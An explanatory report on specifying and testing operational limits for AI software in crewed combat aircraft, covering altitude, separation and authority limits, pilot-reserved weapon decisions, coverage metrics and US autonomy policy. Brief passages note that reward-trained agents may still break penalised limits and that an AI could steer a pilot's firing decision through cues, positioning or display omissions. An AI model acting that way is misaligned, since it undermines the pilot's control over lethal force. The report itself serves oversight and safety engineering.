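# Specifying and Verifying Operational Limits on AI in Crewed Military Aircraft

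## AI functions in a crewed combat aircraft

Several air forces and manufacturers now fly artificial intelligence (AI) software in military aircraft that still carry a pilot. Engineers train most of this software on recorded data or in simulation instead of programming its behaviour explicitly. Its tasks include identifying which radar is transmitting, directing a sensor, and flying the aircraft through an interception. Four aircraft account for much of the work: the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School flies in California; ordinary F-16s converted under the VENOM programme; Lockheed Martin's F-35; and Saab's Gripen E, a Swedish fighter. Most of the flights have been tests or demonstrations, and most public information about them comes from the organisations that ran them.

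An error by AI software can cause an aircraft to crash into the ground or contribute to an attack on the wrong target. Engineers therefore set operational limits, which are stated bounds on what an AI component may do, the states it may put the aircraft in, or the conditions in which crews may use it. Which limits matter depends on where the software runs in the aircraft and what its output can affect.

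### From sensor to weapon

A fighter's radar sends out radio pulses and measures the echoes. An infrared search-and-track sensor detects heat without transmitting anything, and other receivers detect signals from foreign radars and radios, known as emitters. Each source is incomplete. For example, an infrared sensor gives an object's direction accurately but its range poorly, while a radar receiver may reveal the type of equipment transmitting but only its rough location.

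Fusion software works out which of these reports probably come from the same object and merges them into one track, with a position, a speed and a combat identification: friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The cockpit display shows the track as an icon. An F-35 pilot expects to fight far beyond eyesight and depends on those icons, according to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026). The identification depends on reference data. The U.S. Air Force collects emissions from around the world, and analysts at its 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing turn them into "mission data files" for the aircraft. That takes hours for a growing number of systems but can take months for older aircraft. Meanwhile, an unfamiliar signal may come from a new threat or from a well-known radar that has switched modes.

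The pilot looks at the display and acts through two separate systems, one of which is the flight controls. In older aircraft, cables and hydraulic lines connected the stick to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. With fly-by-wire control, sensors measure the pilot's stick movements, and a computer combines these with airspeed, attitude and other data to calculate how far each surface should move. The computer then sends electrical signals to the actuators that move the surfaces. The computer's formulas, called control laws, can also keep the aircraft within limits, such as a maximum load factor (lift divided by weight, which the pilot feels as g).

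In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's commands are electrical signals, so a computer running AI can supply them instead. The X-62A also has programmable control laws, as Army Recognition noted, and can imitate the handling of aircraft as different as a Cessna and a 747.

The other system is the stores management system, the avionics that arm, select and release weapons. Software that can turn the aircraft can fire a missile only if somebody connects it to the stores management system and permits it to send the relevant commands.

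### Three places for AI

AI can advise the pilot. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that a model in the F-35's fusion system had shown its own combat identification on the pilot's display during a Project Overwatch test flight. The model's output is a label that does not control any part of the aircraft. The label can be wrong, and the company published no error rate with its announcement. Good training data is scarce because unfriendly states hide what their aircraft can do, a problem that Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) raised about military AI more generally.

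AI can also operate all or part of a sensor. For example, the French Rafale F4.3 carries the TALIOS targeting pod. Thales, its maker, says the pod's upgraded version uses AI to detect and classify possible targets in images and pre-select options for the pilot, according to Forecast International's *The TALIOS Targeting Pod* (2026). Sorting images is a smaller job than deciding where a sensor should search, and pre-selecting targets is partly a form of advice. The clearest public case of software directing a sensor is from 15 December 2020, when a program named ARTUµ shared the radar of a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft with the pilot during a simulated missile strike. The U.S. Air Force made ARTUµ responsible for using the sensor to find enemy missile launchers and for tactical navigation, while the pilot flew and watched for hostile aircraft.

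Aviation Week's *AI Co-pilot Demo On U-2 Points To Future Applications* reports that the software decided how to divide one radar's time between launchers and self-protection. A sensor-operating AI can therefore change the pilot's exposure to danger without touching the flight controls. The Air Force wants to go further on the X-62A. In August 2024 it told industry it was interested in a radar that machine learning could "directly control", partly through modes that humans could not use, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). By August 2026 it had chosen RTX's PhantomStrike radar but had not yet integrated it.

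Finally, AI can control the aircraft's flight. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that in April 2026, in a test programme named HAVE HEAT, an agent (software that chooses actions such as turns or climbs) flew the X-62A through 27 intercepts of a live T-38 jet over eight flights. Lockheed Martin called the intercepts successful but did not state what counted as success or how many attempts failed, so the count of 27 is hard to interpret. The agent steered the aircraft using data from an infrared pod, but Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* does not describe it as pointing the pod. Using real, and therefore imperfect, sensor data was an advance, because previous tests had relied heavily on simulated inputs, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*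 (2026).

Saab has flown its own AI agents on the Gripen E for around two years, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026). In October 2026 Peter Nilsson, the company's head of advanced programmes, gave the manufacturer's own assessment that the agents were ready for operational deployment and that the customer might need "months, or single digits of years" to absorb them.

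One piece of software can perform more than one function. In 2025, Helsing's Centaur agent both manoeuvred a Gripen E and cued its pilot to fire, according to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. A limit written only for its flying would not have applied to the cues.

### Trained models, reinforcement learning and the safety pilot

A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the frequency and timing of a radar pulse, and produces other numbers, such as a probability for each type of radar that might have sent the pulse. Engineers commonly train an identification model on examples with known answers. A training program compares each output with the correct answer, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. During Project Overwatch, engineers used an automated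 tool to label new emitters after the flight, retrained the model within minutes, and loaded the new version for the next flight.

No such answer sheet exists for air combat, where a good turn now may pay off only half a minute later. Developers therefore often use reinforcement learning. The agent receives a description of the situation in a simulator and chooses an action. The simulator calculates what happens next, and a scoring rule returns a reward, perhaps positive for reaching a good firing position and strongly negative for hitting the ground. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected value of

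r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one time step and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent acts ten times a second. A crash ten seconds away is then 100 steps away, and its penalty counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of what it would count for immediately.

Developers can put a penalty for breaking a limit into the scoring rule, and the agent will usually learn to break it less often. But the penalty is only one term in the total score, so training can still favour breaking the limit if doing so earns enough reward from the other terms.

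Learning of this kind requires many repetitions. FlightGlobal reported that the Air Force trained ARTUµ with more than half a million computer simulations. Saab says its new computing centre can run a one-hour flight test a billion times in the period its older equipment needed for 1,200 runs. This speed-up of more than 800,000 times is Saab's own figure, and it is very large to attribute to new processors.

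More simulator training helps an AI agent only as far as the simulator resembles the aircraft. For a series of missile-evasion tests on the X-62A, engineers tuned an F-16 simulator to match the aircraft's aerodynamics and its modified flight controls, then tested the agent in the simulator before flying it through more than one hundred test points. The X-62A's operators also fed performance data from real flights back into development, according to Fortune (2024).

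A mismatch would show in the first real flights, so a safety pilot is aboard who can disengage the AI and take control. The X-62A always flies with one, FlightGlobal noted when Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the front seat in May 2024. In the VENOM F-16s, which first flew under an agent's control in July 2026, the pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control, according to DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency. However, there is a limit to what a safety pilot can prevent. During the X-62A's mock dogfights, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to the U.S. Air Force. At that speed an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, which leaves a pilot very little time to recognize an error and react.

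### In the loop and on the loop

Officials and journalists often describe the pilot's role with one of two phrases. "Human in the loop" usually means that the system waits for a person to act before it goes ahead, so it stops if the pilot does nothing. "Human on the loop" usually means that the system goes ahead by itself unless the person watching it intervenes.

Semafor used "in the loop" for the human role alongside Project Overwatch, and DARPA described the VENOM flights as "human-on-the-loop" experimentation. Neither defined its term. The larger problem is that neither term specifies which decision it refers to, and a combat aircraft involves many decisions at once.

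On the U-2 flight, the ARTUµ software chose when the radar would search only for missile launchers, even though "in the loop" would seem a fair description of the pilot, who flew the aircraft and coordinated with ARTUµ about the radar. In the Gripen E flights, Centaur carried out manoeuvres on the pilot's behalf, which fits "on the loop", but it also gave the pilot firing cues to act on, which fits "in the loop", so both descriptions apply to the same agent on the same flight. With Project Overwatch, the pilot decides what to do about an identification but does not make it. If the pilot has only seconds to respond and no independent evidence about the emitter, that decision may amount to accepting the label.

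A usable description has to cover each decision separately. It should state who or what makes the decision, what information the pilot has, how long the pilot has to object, and what the aircraft does if the pilot doesn't respond.

### Why learned software is harder to check

The first autopilots appeared in the early 1910s, Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, told Prince in *The AI Test Force*. They followed rules that people had written, an approach Valpiani compared to a car's cruise control, which holds 30 miles per hour until the driver tells it to stop. Writing rules for driving through central New York would be far harder, because nobody can list every situation in advance. Machine learning is attractive for air combat because its situations can't all be listed in advance either.

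When they use AI, engineers give up a form of checking they have long relied on. Suppose a controller must never command a descent below 5,000 feet. In hand-written software, a programmer writes a condition that compares the altitude with 5,000. A reviewer can find that line, and a tester can try values just above and just below the threshold. If the line is wrong, a programmer can correct it and work out which other parts of the program the correction affects.

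A learned controller has no line of code that enforces an altitude requirement. Its code mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, and the same code could run an agent that climbs at 5,000 feet or one that dives. The behaviour comes from training and is spread across the weights. Engineers can trace the requirement to a penalty in the scoring rule or to a set of practice scenarios used in training.

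Valpiani also said that such an algorithm, given the same task twice, may produce two completely different outcomes. Once training has ended and the weights are fixed, many models give the same output for exactly the same input, unless their designers have built in a random choice. But the input is never exactly the same on two flights. The airspeed differs by a knot, or the infrared track is slightly noisier, and a small difference may be enough to change a left turn into a right one. Engineers can calculate the output for any particular input, but they have difficulty knowing what the outputs will be across all the inputs the aircraft might encounter.

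Testing every case is impossible, even for a simple agent. Ten inputs that can each take 100 values have 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer checking a million of them every second would need more than three million years. Most of those combinations would never occur in flight, and testing a well-chosen sample can provide good evidence about similar conditions. It provides much less evidence about unusual conditions, where a pilot would most want assurance. Retraining also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Lockheed Martin presents the quick update between flights as an advantage of Project Overwatch, but the update produces a model with different weights, and tests of the earlier version do not establish how the new one behaves.

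Hand-written software also has hidden faults, and tracing a requirement to a line of code does not prove that the requirement was sensible. But engineers can repair a faulty written rule, whereas they generally have to retrain a faulty learned controller and then check what else has changed.

Valpiani justified flying immature agents on the X-62A by pointing to the boundaries of the system, which he said keep the aircraft and crew from ever really being at risk, even when the software performs poorly. His case did not depend on understanding the agents completely, so it moves the burden of proof from the agent to the system around it. The remaining engineering question is how an aircraft can safely use a component when nobody can predict its every output.

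## What an operational limit is and how it becomes a testable requirement

Before an aircraft can safely use software that nobody can fully predict, engineers must state what the software must not do, precisely enough for a test to show a violation. A tester can check the requirement "The agent shall not take the aircraft below 5,000 feet above sea level" by comparing the recorded altitude with the limit, but "The agent shall fly safely" gives the tester nothing to measure.

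Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, worked through this step for a hypothetical test flight in which a neural network would fly an X-62A or a Learjet into formation with another aircraft. They started with unacceptable losses, such as a death or a flight into prohibited airspace. They then identified the hazards that could lead to those losses and turned each into a requirement containing "shall". The hazard of leaving the permitted airspace became a requirement not to leave it, which a tester can check against a map. Another requirement forbids "an excessively aggressive maneuver". They tie this to what the pilot and the structure can withstand, but a tester would still need a numerical load factor to check it.

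### Four kinds of limit

Operational limits on an AI component fall into four kinds, and engineers write each in a different form. The examples below are invented.

| Kind | What it bounds | Written form | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State limit | The aircraft's physical state | An inequality | Load factor stays at or below 7 g |
| Authority limit | The devices and commands the AI can affect, and by how much | A table of permitted interfaces | The agent may move the throttle but not the landing gear |
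| Domain limit | The conditions in which crews may use the AI | Ranges of operating parameters | Daylight, 250 to 450 knots, infrared sensor working |
| Reserved decision | A choice that only the pilot may make | A rule about the order of events | Pilot consent comes before every weapon release |

Guarding against one danger often takes several limits. To keep an agent from flying the aircraft into the ground, engineers might set an altitude floor, give the agent no way to switch off the ground-collision warning, allow the agent to be used only over flat terrain, and leave any descent below the floor to the pilot.

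### Penalties and rules of engagement

A penalty in a training reward discourages a behaviour without ruling it out. An agent that crosses an altitude floor once in 10,000 simulated flights has broken the limit, even though its score may be nearly perfect.

Penalties are still useful for behaviour that is undesirable but not always dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues list several "soft safety constraints", which they would use in training but not strictly enforce. For example, when the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally, the follower's nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail. Another constraint keeps the follower out of the leader's jet wash. Crossing the wash quickly may do no harm, but staying in it can wear out the aircraft or cause a loss of control. A strict ban would treat both cases alike, although engineers could also limit how many seconds the follower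 spends there.

Rules of engagement also differ from operational limits. They are orders that tell military personnel when and how they may use force. Personnel have to interpret these orders and answer for the result, and commanders can change them from one mission to the next. An operational limit constrains equipment, and engineers test it before the flight. A rule of engagement may lead to a limit. For example, if pilots must identify a target by eye, engineers can make that identification a reserved decision. But software that stays within all its limits can still contribute to an attack that breaks the rules of engagement.

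### State limits as inequalities

Engineers write a state limit as h(x) ≥ 0, where x is the aircraft's state, including its position, speed and attitude. The function h gives a single number that is positive inside the limit, zero on the boundary and negative outside. For a floor of 5,000 feet, h(x) is the altitude minus 5,000. For a maximum of 7 g, it is 7 minus the current load factor. For a geofence, a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross, it can be the distance to the nearest edge. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used functions of this kind for load factor, altitude and geofence limits on the X-62A. Engineers can combine several limits by taking the smallest h at each moment. If that value is at least zero, all of the limits hold.

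To test the limit, an engineer calculates h throughout a recorded flight and looks for negative values. The requirement has to specify how much measurement error the test allows and which altitude measurement to use, since barometric and satellite readings can differ by hundreds of feet.

An aircraft can be within the limit and already be unable to avoid breaking it. Suppose an aircraft is at 5,100 feet, diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second. Its h is 100, so the limit holds. But even an immediate 9 g pull-out would use up about 350 feet, so it will cross the floor whatever the pilot or the software does. As Singletary and colleagues point out, it may be impossible to keep an aircraft inside a set of permitted states from every starting point in that set. The requirement therefore also needs a smaller set, containing only the states from which the aircraft can still recover in time.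 To define this set, engineers must choose a recovery manoeuvre, a load factor and a reaction delay. A later section covers filters that enforce the smaller set in flight.

Some state limits apply only under a condition, and these are easy to get slightly wrong. Hobbs and colleagues describe a soft constraint that keeps the follower "at or below" the leader's altitude when the two are within 500 feet horizontally, so that the safety pilot can see the leader. Their formula, however, requires the leader to be strictly higher. The difference hardly matters in flight, but a test program will follow the formula and count equal altitudes as a violation, even though the written constraint allows them.

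### Authority limits as tables

For an authority limit, engineers make a table of every message or signal that the AI's computer may send, with the permitted range and rate of change for each. A table for a manoeuvring agent might allow pitch and roll commands up to a stated rate, allow throttle commands between idle and full military power, and let the agent read the radar's track list but not change it. Anything not in the table should be forbidden. A tester can send commands that are not in the table, or values outside the permitted range, and check that nothing in the aircraft responds.

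The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a similar idea in its concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance for civil aviation. An "allocation scheme" is the full set of tasks that either the human or the AI may perform, and an "allocation pattern" is the division of those tasks at a particular time. In the paper's example, a system that manages altitude may move the flaps and set thrust but has no access to any other aircraft function. During the cruise, it might use only part of that authority. A list of tasks is a good start but is too coarse for a test, because a tester cannot work out from "manage altitude" which messages the flight-control computer should reject.

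### Reserved decisions as rules about order

A reserved decision depends on what happened before what, which an inequality on the aircraft's present state cannot express. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, can. The rule that every weapon release must follow a pilot's consent no older than T seconds looks like this:

G (release → P≤T consent)

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if this, then that", and P≤T means "at some moment in the last T seconds". A program can check the rule against a flight recording. For each release at time t, it searches for a consent between t − T and t, and it reports a violation if it finds none.

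Suppose a rule requires each weapon release to come within 5 seconds after the pilot consents, and the pilot consents 10 seconds into the recording. A release at 13 seconds passes and one at 16 seconds fails. But releases at 12 and 14 seconds both pass, even if the pilot meant to fire only one missile. A release at an aircraft the pilot didn't intend to target can also pass, as can one after the pilot has changed their mind. A better rule requires that the consent was for the same weapon and target, that the pilot has not cancelled it, and that no earlier release has used it up.

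If T is too long, a consent may relate to a situation that no longer exists, since two aircraft closing at 1,000 knots come about 1.4 nautical miles nearer in 5 seconds. But valid consents will expire before they can take effect if T is shorter than the time between trigger and missile launch. The two events also need a common clock, because an error of half a second can change the result for a release close to the limit.

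A system that never releases anything satisfies the consent rule. Hobbs and colleagues examine each command for four kinds of fault: it is given in the wrong context, is not given when needed, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or ends too soon. The consent rule covers only some of these, so a separate requirement is needed that the weapon fire when the pilot asks for it.

### A worked example: "the AI must not control weapons"

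This sentence seems clear as a policy, but it defines none of its main words, as a requirement must. "The AI" could mean the agent flying the aircraft, the model that identifies targets or the guidance software inside the missile. "Control" could mean firing, arming, aiming or recommending. Here, "the AI" means all learned software on the aircraft's own computers, and "weapons" means the missiles, bombs and gun connected to the stores management system. The sentence then becomes four requirements.

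| Subject | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Command paths | No message from the AI's computer shall cause the stores management system to arm, select or release a weapon, either directly or through another computer. | Trace every data path from the AI's computer. On a ground rig with inert weapons, send every arm, select and release message from that computer, including faulty ones, and confirm that nothing happens. |
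| Arming state | Only the pilot's switch shall change the arming state. | Engage the AI, disengage it, crash it and cut its power in each arming state, and confirm that the state does not change. |
| Target designation | A weapon shall accept a target only after the pilot selects it. If the target then changes, the pilot's consent shall lapse. | Make the AI propose a different target between consent and release, and confirm that the system blocks the release. |
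| Display labelling | Every identification or firing cue from the AI shall carry a mark that distinguishes it from other information. | Feed the display a known mixture of AI and other tracks and check every mark. Then ask pilots in a simulator where each identification came from, and count the errors. |

The arming test is the most complete because three arming states and four events give only 12 combinations, and a team can try them all. The path test depends on finding every path, including those through a mission computer that passes on data from several sources. The labelling test needs a pass mark, such as 95 correct answers out of 100 within two seconds, and somebody has to justify it.

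An aircraft could pass all four tests while the AI still largely determined who came under attack. A fighter's gun points where the nose points, so an agent with permission to turn the aircraft can aim the gun without sending any message to the stores management system. An agent can also fly the pilot into a position where firing is the only good option. A pilot with only seconds to decide may accept a wrong identification, even if it is clearly labelled. Helsing's Centaur cued a Gripen pilot to fire, which required no connection to the weapon.

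Omissions are even harder to exclude. If the AI directs the radar, as ARTUµ did on the U-2, it may never point the radar at the airliner behind the target. It could also stop following the target while a missile in flight still needs updates from the aircraft. An identification from the AI may lose its mark when fusion software merges it with other reports or when a datalink sends it to another aircraft.

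Engineers can write further requirements for each of these cases, such as a minimum time between a cue and a release, or a second identification from a source the AI does not influence. But the list of ways to influence a decision has no obvious end. The four requirements support a narrower claim than the original sentence: the AI cannot itself arm or fire a weapon, or assign it a target, through any path the engineers examined. The next section covers which decisions a pilot must keep and how interlocks protect them.

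### Operational domains and how to measure their coverage

A passed test is also evidence only for conditions like those of the test. The hypothetical flight that Hobbs and colleagues analysed would take place only in daylight, in good visibility, with two aircraft and no adversary, and with every scenario planned and simulated beforehand. If conditions changed, the pilots would take control and end the test. That relies on somebody noticing the change, and people may miss a subtle one, such as an infrared sensor becoming slightly noisier than it was in training.

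EASA defines operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions in which the whole AI-based system should work. The operational design domain (ODD) is the more detailed set for the learned component inside it. It covers the parameters, their ranges, how often different values should occur, and how the parameters depend on one another. For example, a landing system's OD might include light rain, while the ODD of its vision model adds camera brightness and blur. The ODD is often narrower than the OD because the model may perform well enough in only part of it, in which case something other than the model has to handle the remaining conditions.

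Dependencies between limits are important in a fighter because an agent's permitted speed range may change with altitude, and its permitted load factor may change with the stores under the wings. Listing the ranges in separate rows, without these dependencies, would permit combinations that the aircraft cannot fly safely. Engineers have little settled practice for specifying such limits. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes the step from a system's domain to a learned component's domain as less well understood than conventional aircraft development. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a standard table for specifying both domains, because EASA does not provide one.

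The list of parameters may be incomplete. EASA calls an input a "novelty" if it falls within every listed range but would fall outside a properly described domain. Air combat could produce many such inputs. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A did not then integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. The HAVE HEAT intercepts have since added a real infrared sensor, but they did not involve a real enemy.

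Once the domain is on paper, engineers have to show that their test data covers it. EASA suggests dividing each parameter into intervals, so that the domain becomes a collection of boxes, and counting the data points in each box. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision by climbing or descending. It has only five inputs:

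- the other aircraft's relative altitude, in 100 intervals
- each aircraft's vertical speed, in 32 intervals
- the time until the closest approach, in 60 intervals
- the previous advice, with 9 values

Multiplying these (100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9) gives 55,296,000 boxes. Stefani and colleagues assumed that the other aircraft flew level and left out the previous advice, which reduced the total to 192,000. They then removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically or too far apart in altitude to meet in the time available. At a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, for example, an aircraft can climb or descend only about 267 feet in the last five seconds before the closest approach. Removing these cases left 76,416 boxes.

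The team's 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations fell into only 2,001 of the remaining boxes, or 2.62 percent. Those simulations had not aimed at full coverage, but the result shows that a large amount of data can leave most of a domain untested. The method also lists the empty boxes, which engineers can turn into new scenarios. However, a box counts as covered once a single data point falls in it, whether or not the system gave the right advice. The reductions also depend on other aircraft flying predictably, but an opponent in a dogfight does not fly level, and an aircraft that is moving away may turn back.

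When engineers cannot test every combination of values, they can test every pair instead. Ten parameters with ten intervals each have ten billion combinations but only 4,500 pairs, and each test covers 45 pairs. A suite of a few hundred tests could therefore cover every pair, but it might miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide.

Coverage of this kind ignores how often each condition occurs. A companion paper, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measures that separately by comparing the expected distribution of a parameter, P, with its distribution in the data, Q:

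D = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

D is zero when the distribution of the test data matches that of expected operation. Suppose an aircraft will spend half its time below 20,000 feet, but 90 percent of the test data comes from there. D is then about 0.51, using natural logarithms. If 60 percent of the data comes from there instead, D falls to about 0.02. The paper proposes rating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure. These thresholds are the paper's own, since EASA sets none.

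The measure requires a probability distribution, P, which should be based on real data if possible, and otherwise on simulation, physical assumptions or expert judgement. For an enemy's tactics, expert judgement may be almost the only source. An intelligent enemy will also look for the conditions that are improbable under P.

### Minimum separation in a dogfight

A dogfight is a close-range fight in which each aircraft tries to get behind the other. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes it as a three-dimensional geometry problem, which suggests that a separation limit should be easy to write. Hobbs and colleagues' limit requires that the distance between the two aircraft, minus a minimum safe distance, never fall below zero.

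Suppose the minimum separation is 500 feet and two aircraft approach head-on with a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second. A position report that is 0.2 seconds old is wrong by about 350 feet, so the minimum for measured separation has to be well above 500 feet. An aircraft accelerating sideways at 5 g needs about 2.5 seconds to move 500 feet, so it must start its turn when the other aircraft is about 4,400 feet away, not counting the time it takes to roll. At 1,000 feet, the separation is still above the minimum, but the aircraft can no longer turn in time to keep it there.

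Even the 4,400 feet assumes that the other aircraft flies straight. In the formation test that Hobbs and colleagues planned, the leader would fly a pre-planned manoeuvre with only bounded deviations. A dogfight opponent may turn towards the agent, and no separation is safe against every possible turn, so the requirement has to include an assumption about the opponent, such as a maximum load factor or an agreement to break off at a set distance. The requirement also has to be compatible with the other limits. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports X-62A simulations in which the researchers had to tune their safety controller so that avoiding a collision did not break other constraints.

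Minimum separation can become a testable limit in training because both sides can accept the assumptions behind it, which an enemy in combat has not done. A rule that applied only to friendly aircraft would depend on combat identification, which may itself come from a learned model.

### Hostile intent

Hostile intent poses a different problem, because nobody can say what to measure. No sensor detects hostile intent as US rules of engagement describe it, which is the threat of imminent use of force. The rules base the judgment of whether force is imminent on all the facts known at the time.

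An engineer could use conditions that sensors can detect as a substitute for hostile intent. For example, software might report hostile intent if an aircraft comes within 20 miles, points its radar at the pilot and does not answer the radio. A tester can check whether the software applies these conditions correctly, but that test would not show whether they indicate intent. A nervous patrol with a broken radio could meet all three, while an attacker using only an infrared sensor might never switch on its radar. Collecting more examples would not settle the matter, because each example must be labelled with what the pilot intended, and investigators may disagree about that even after an incident.

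Engineers can instead treat the judgement as a reserved decision. The AI may report that an aircraft has turned towards the pilot, accelerated or switched on its radar. It must not produce the label "hostile intent", and no automatic function may use such a label as a condition. A tester can check this by examining the list of possible outputs and the functions that receive them. The AI can still influence the judgement under this requirement. For example, a display that shows the turn and the radar but omits an unanswered radio call from the other aircraft could make a harmless aircraft look hostile.

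## Decisions reserved for the pilot, with weapons release as the main case

A pilot judges hostile intent mentally but carries out a decision to fire through physical controls. For decades, combat aircraft have required the pilot to operate several switches before a weapon leaves the aircraft, with the avionics running their own checks in between. Adding AI need not change these steps, but it can change what the pilot knows when taking them.

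### From master arm to release

The details differ between aircraft, but the F-16 is fairly typical. The pilot first sets the master arm switch, which has positions for off, armed and simulated. The pilot then selects a weapon and designates a target, for example by placing a cursor over a radar track and pressing a switch. For a guided missile, the designation also determines which target data the aircraft passes to the weapon. Finally, the pilot presses the weapon release button on the stick to launch a missile or drop a bomb, or pulls the trigger to fire the gun.

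The button sends a request to the stores management system, which releases the weapon only if certain conditions, called interlocks, are met. The aircraft must be off the ground, the weapon must signal that it is ready, and on an aircraft with internal weapons the bay doors must be open. MIL-STD-1760, the US military standard for connecting weapons to aircraft, adds a separate electrical line named "release consent". The weapon receives most of its commands as digital messages, but it should act on the most dangerous ones only while that line is live, so a stray message should not be able to launch a missile by itself.

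Interlocks confirm that somebody pressed the button and that the equipment is ready. They can detect a closed bay door or a failed battery, but they cannot detect that the pilot has designated the wrong aircraft.

A pilot's consent to release a weapon can extend over a period of time. In one long-established bombing mode, the pilot holds the button down and the computer drops the bomb when it calculates that the bomb will hit. Letting go before then cancels the drop. A missile launch is harder to cancel. Some missiles switch on their own radar for the last part of the flight, and by then the pilot may be unable to stop them.

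### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on these decisions is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers armed aircraft with people aboard as well as drones. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

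The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), the US delegation to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the 2012 version's wording without resolving its ambiguities.

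The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that a person can meet the requirement for human judgment by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Neither manual control nor a human in the loop is necessarily required. The agency's *Defense Primer* (2026) also notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The directive therefore contains no general rule that a pilot must press a button for each release.

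The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under the directive's definition, a semi-autonomous system may still identify possible targets, cue them to the operator, rank them and even time the shot. An F-35 whose pilot designates every target would remain semi-autonomous even if a learned model supplied every identification and the pilot had no other information to rely on.

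Most autonomous systems, unlike semi-autonomous ones, need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts some autonomous systems from this review, including human-supervised systems that defend a crewed platform against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at objects such as incoming missiles.

Some of the directive's other requirements are much closer to being testable. The interface must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and give feedback on the system's status. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its operator intended must stop or request further input. The directive also instructs officials to produce "concrete, testable requirements" for the Pentagon's ethical principles on AI, so it evidently treats those principles as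 not yet testable.

That translation appears patchy. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four reported that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

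### The pending revision and allied policies

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The order does not prescribe new wording on human judgment. That month, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked what would protect service members if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026).

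The deadline was 3 September. News outlets had not reported a new version by early December, but one may exist, since the Pentagon had approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it.

Congress may settle some of the wording itself. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define it. Systems would need a way for people to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe that returns manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The records might be the most useful requirement for an AI that identifies aircraft, because an investigator could find out what the model had shown the pilot. The House version is less specific. The House passed its bill in July, but Senate Democrats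 blocked the Senate's in protest over the war with Iran, and it had not moved by late October, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

Allied governments use different terms for the human role in autonomous weapons. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, counts three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners. Britain's Ministry of Defence, in its 2022 policy on military AI, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepts that people may do this by setting the system's parameters in advance. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Sweden and six other European governments proposed outlawing lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and keeping "appropriate human control" over the rest.

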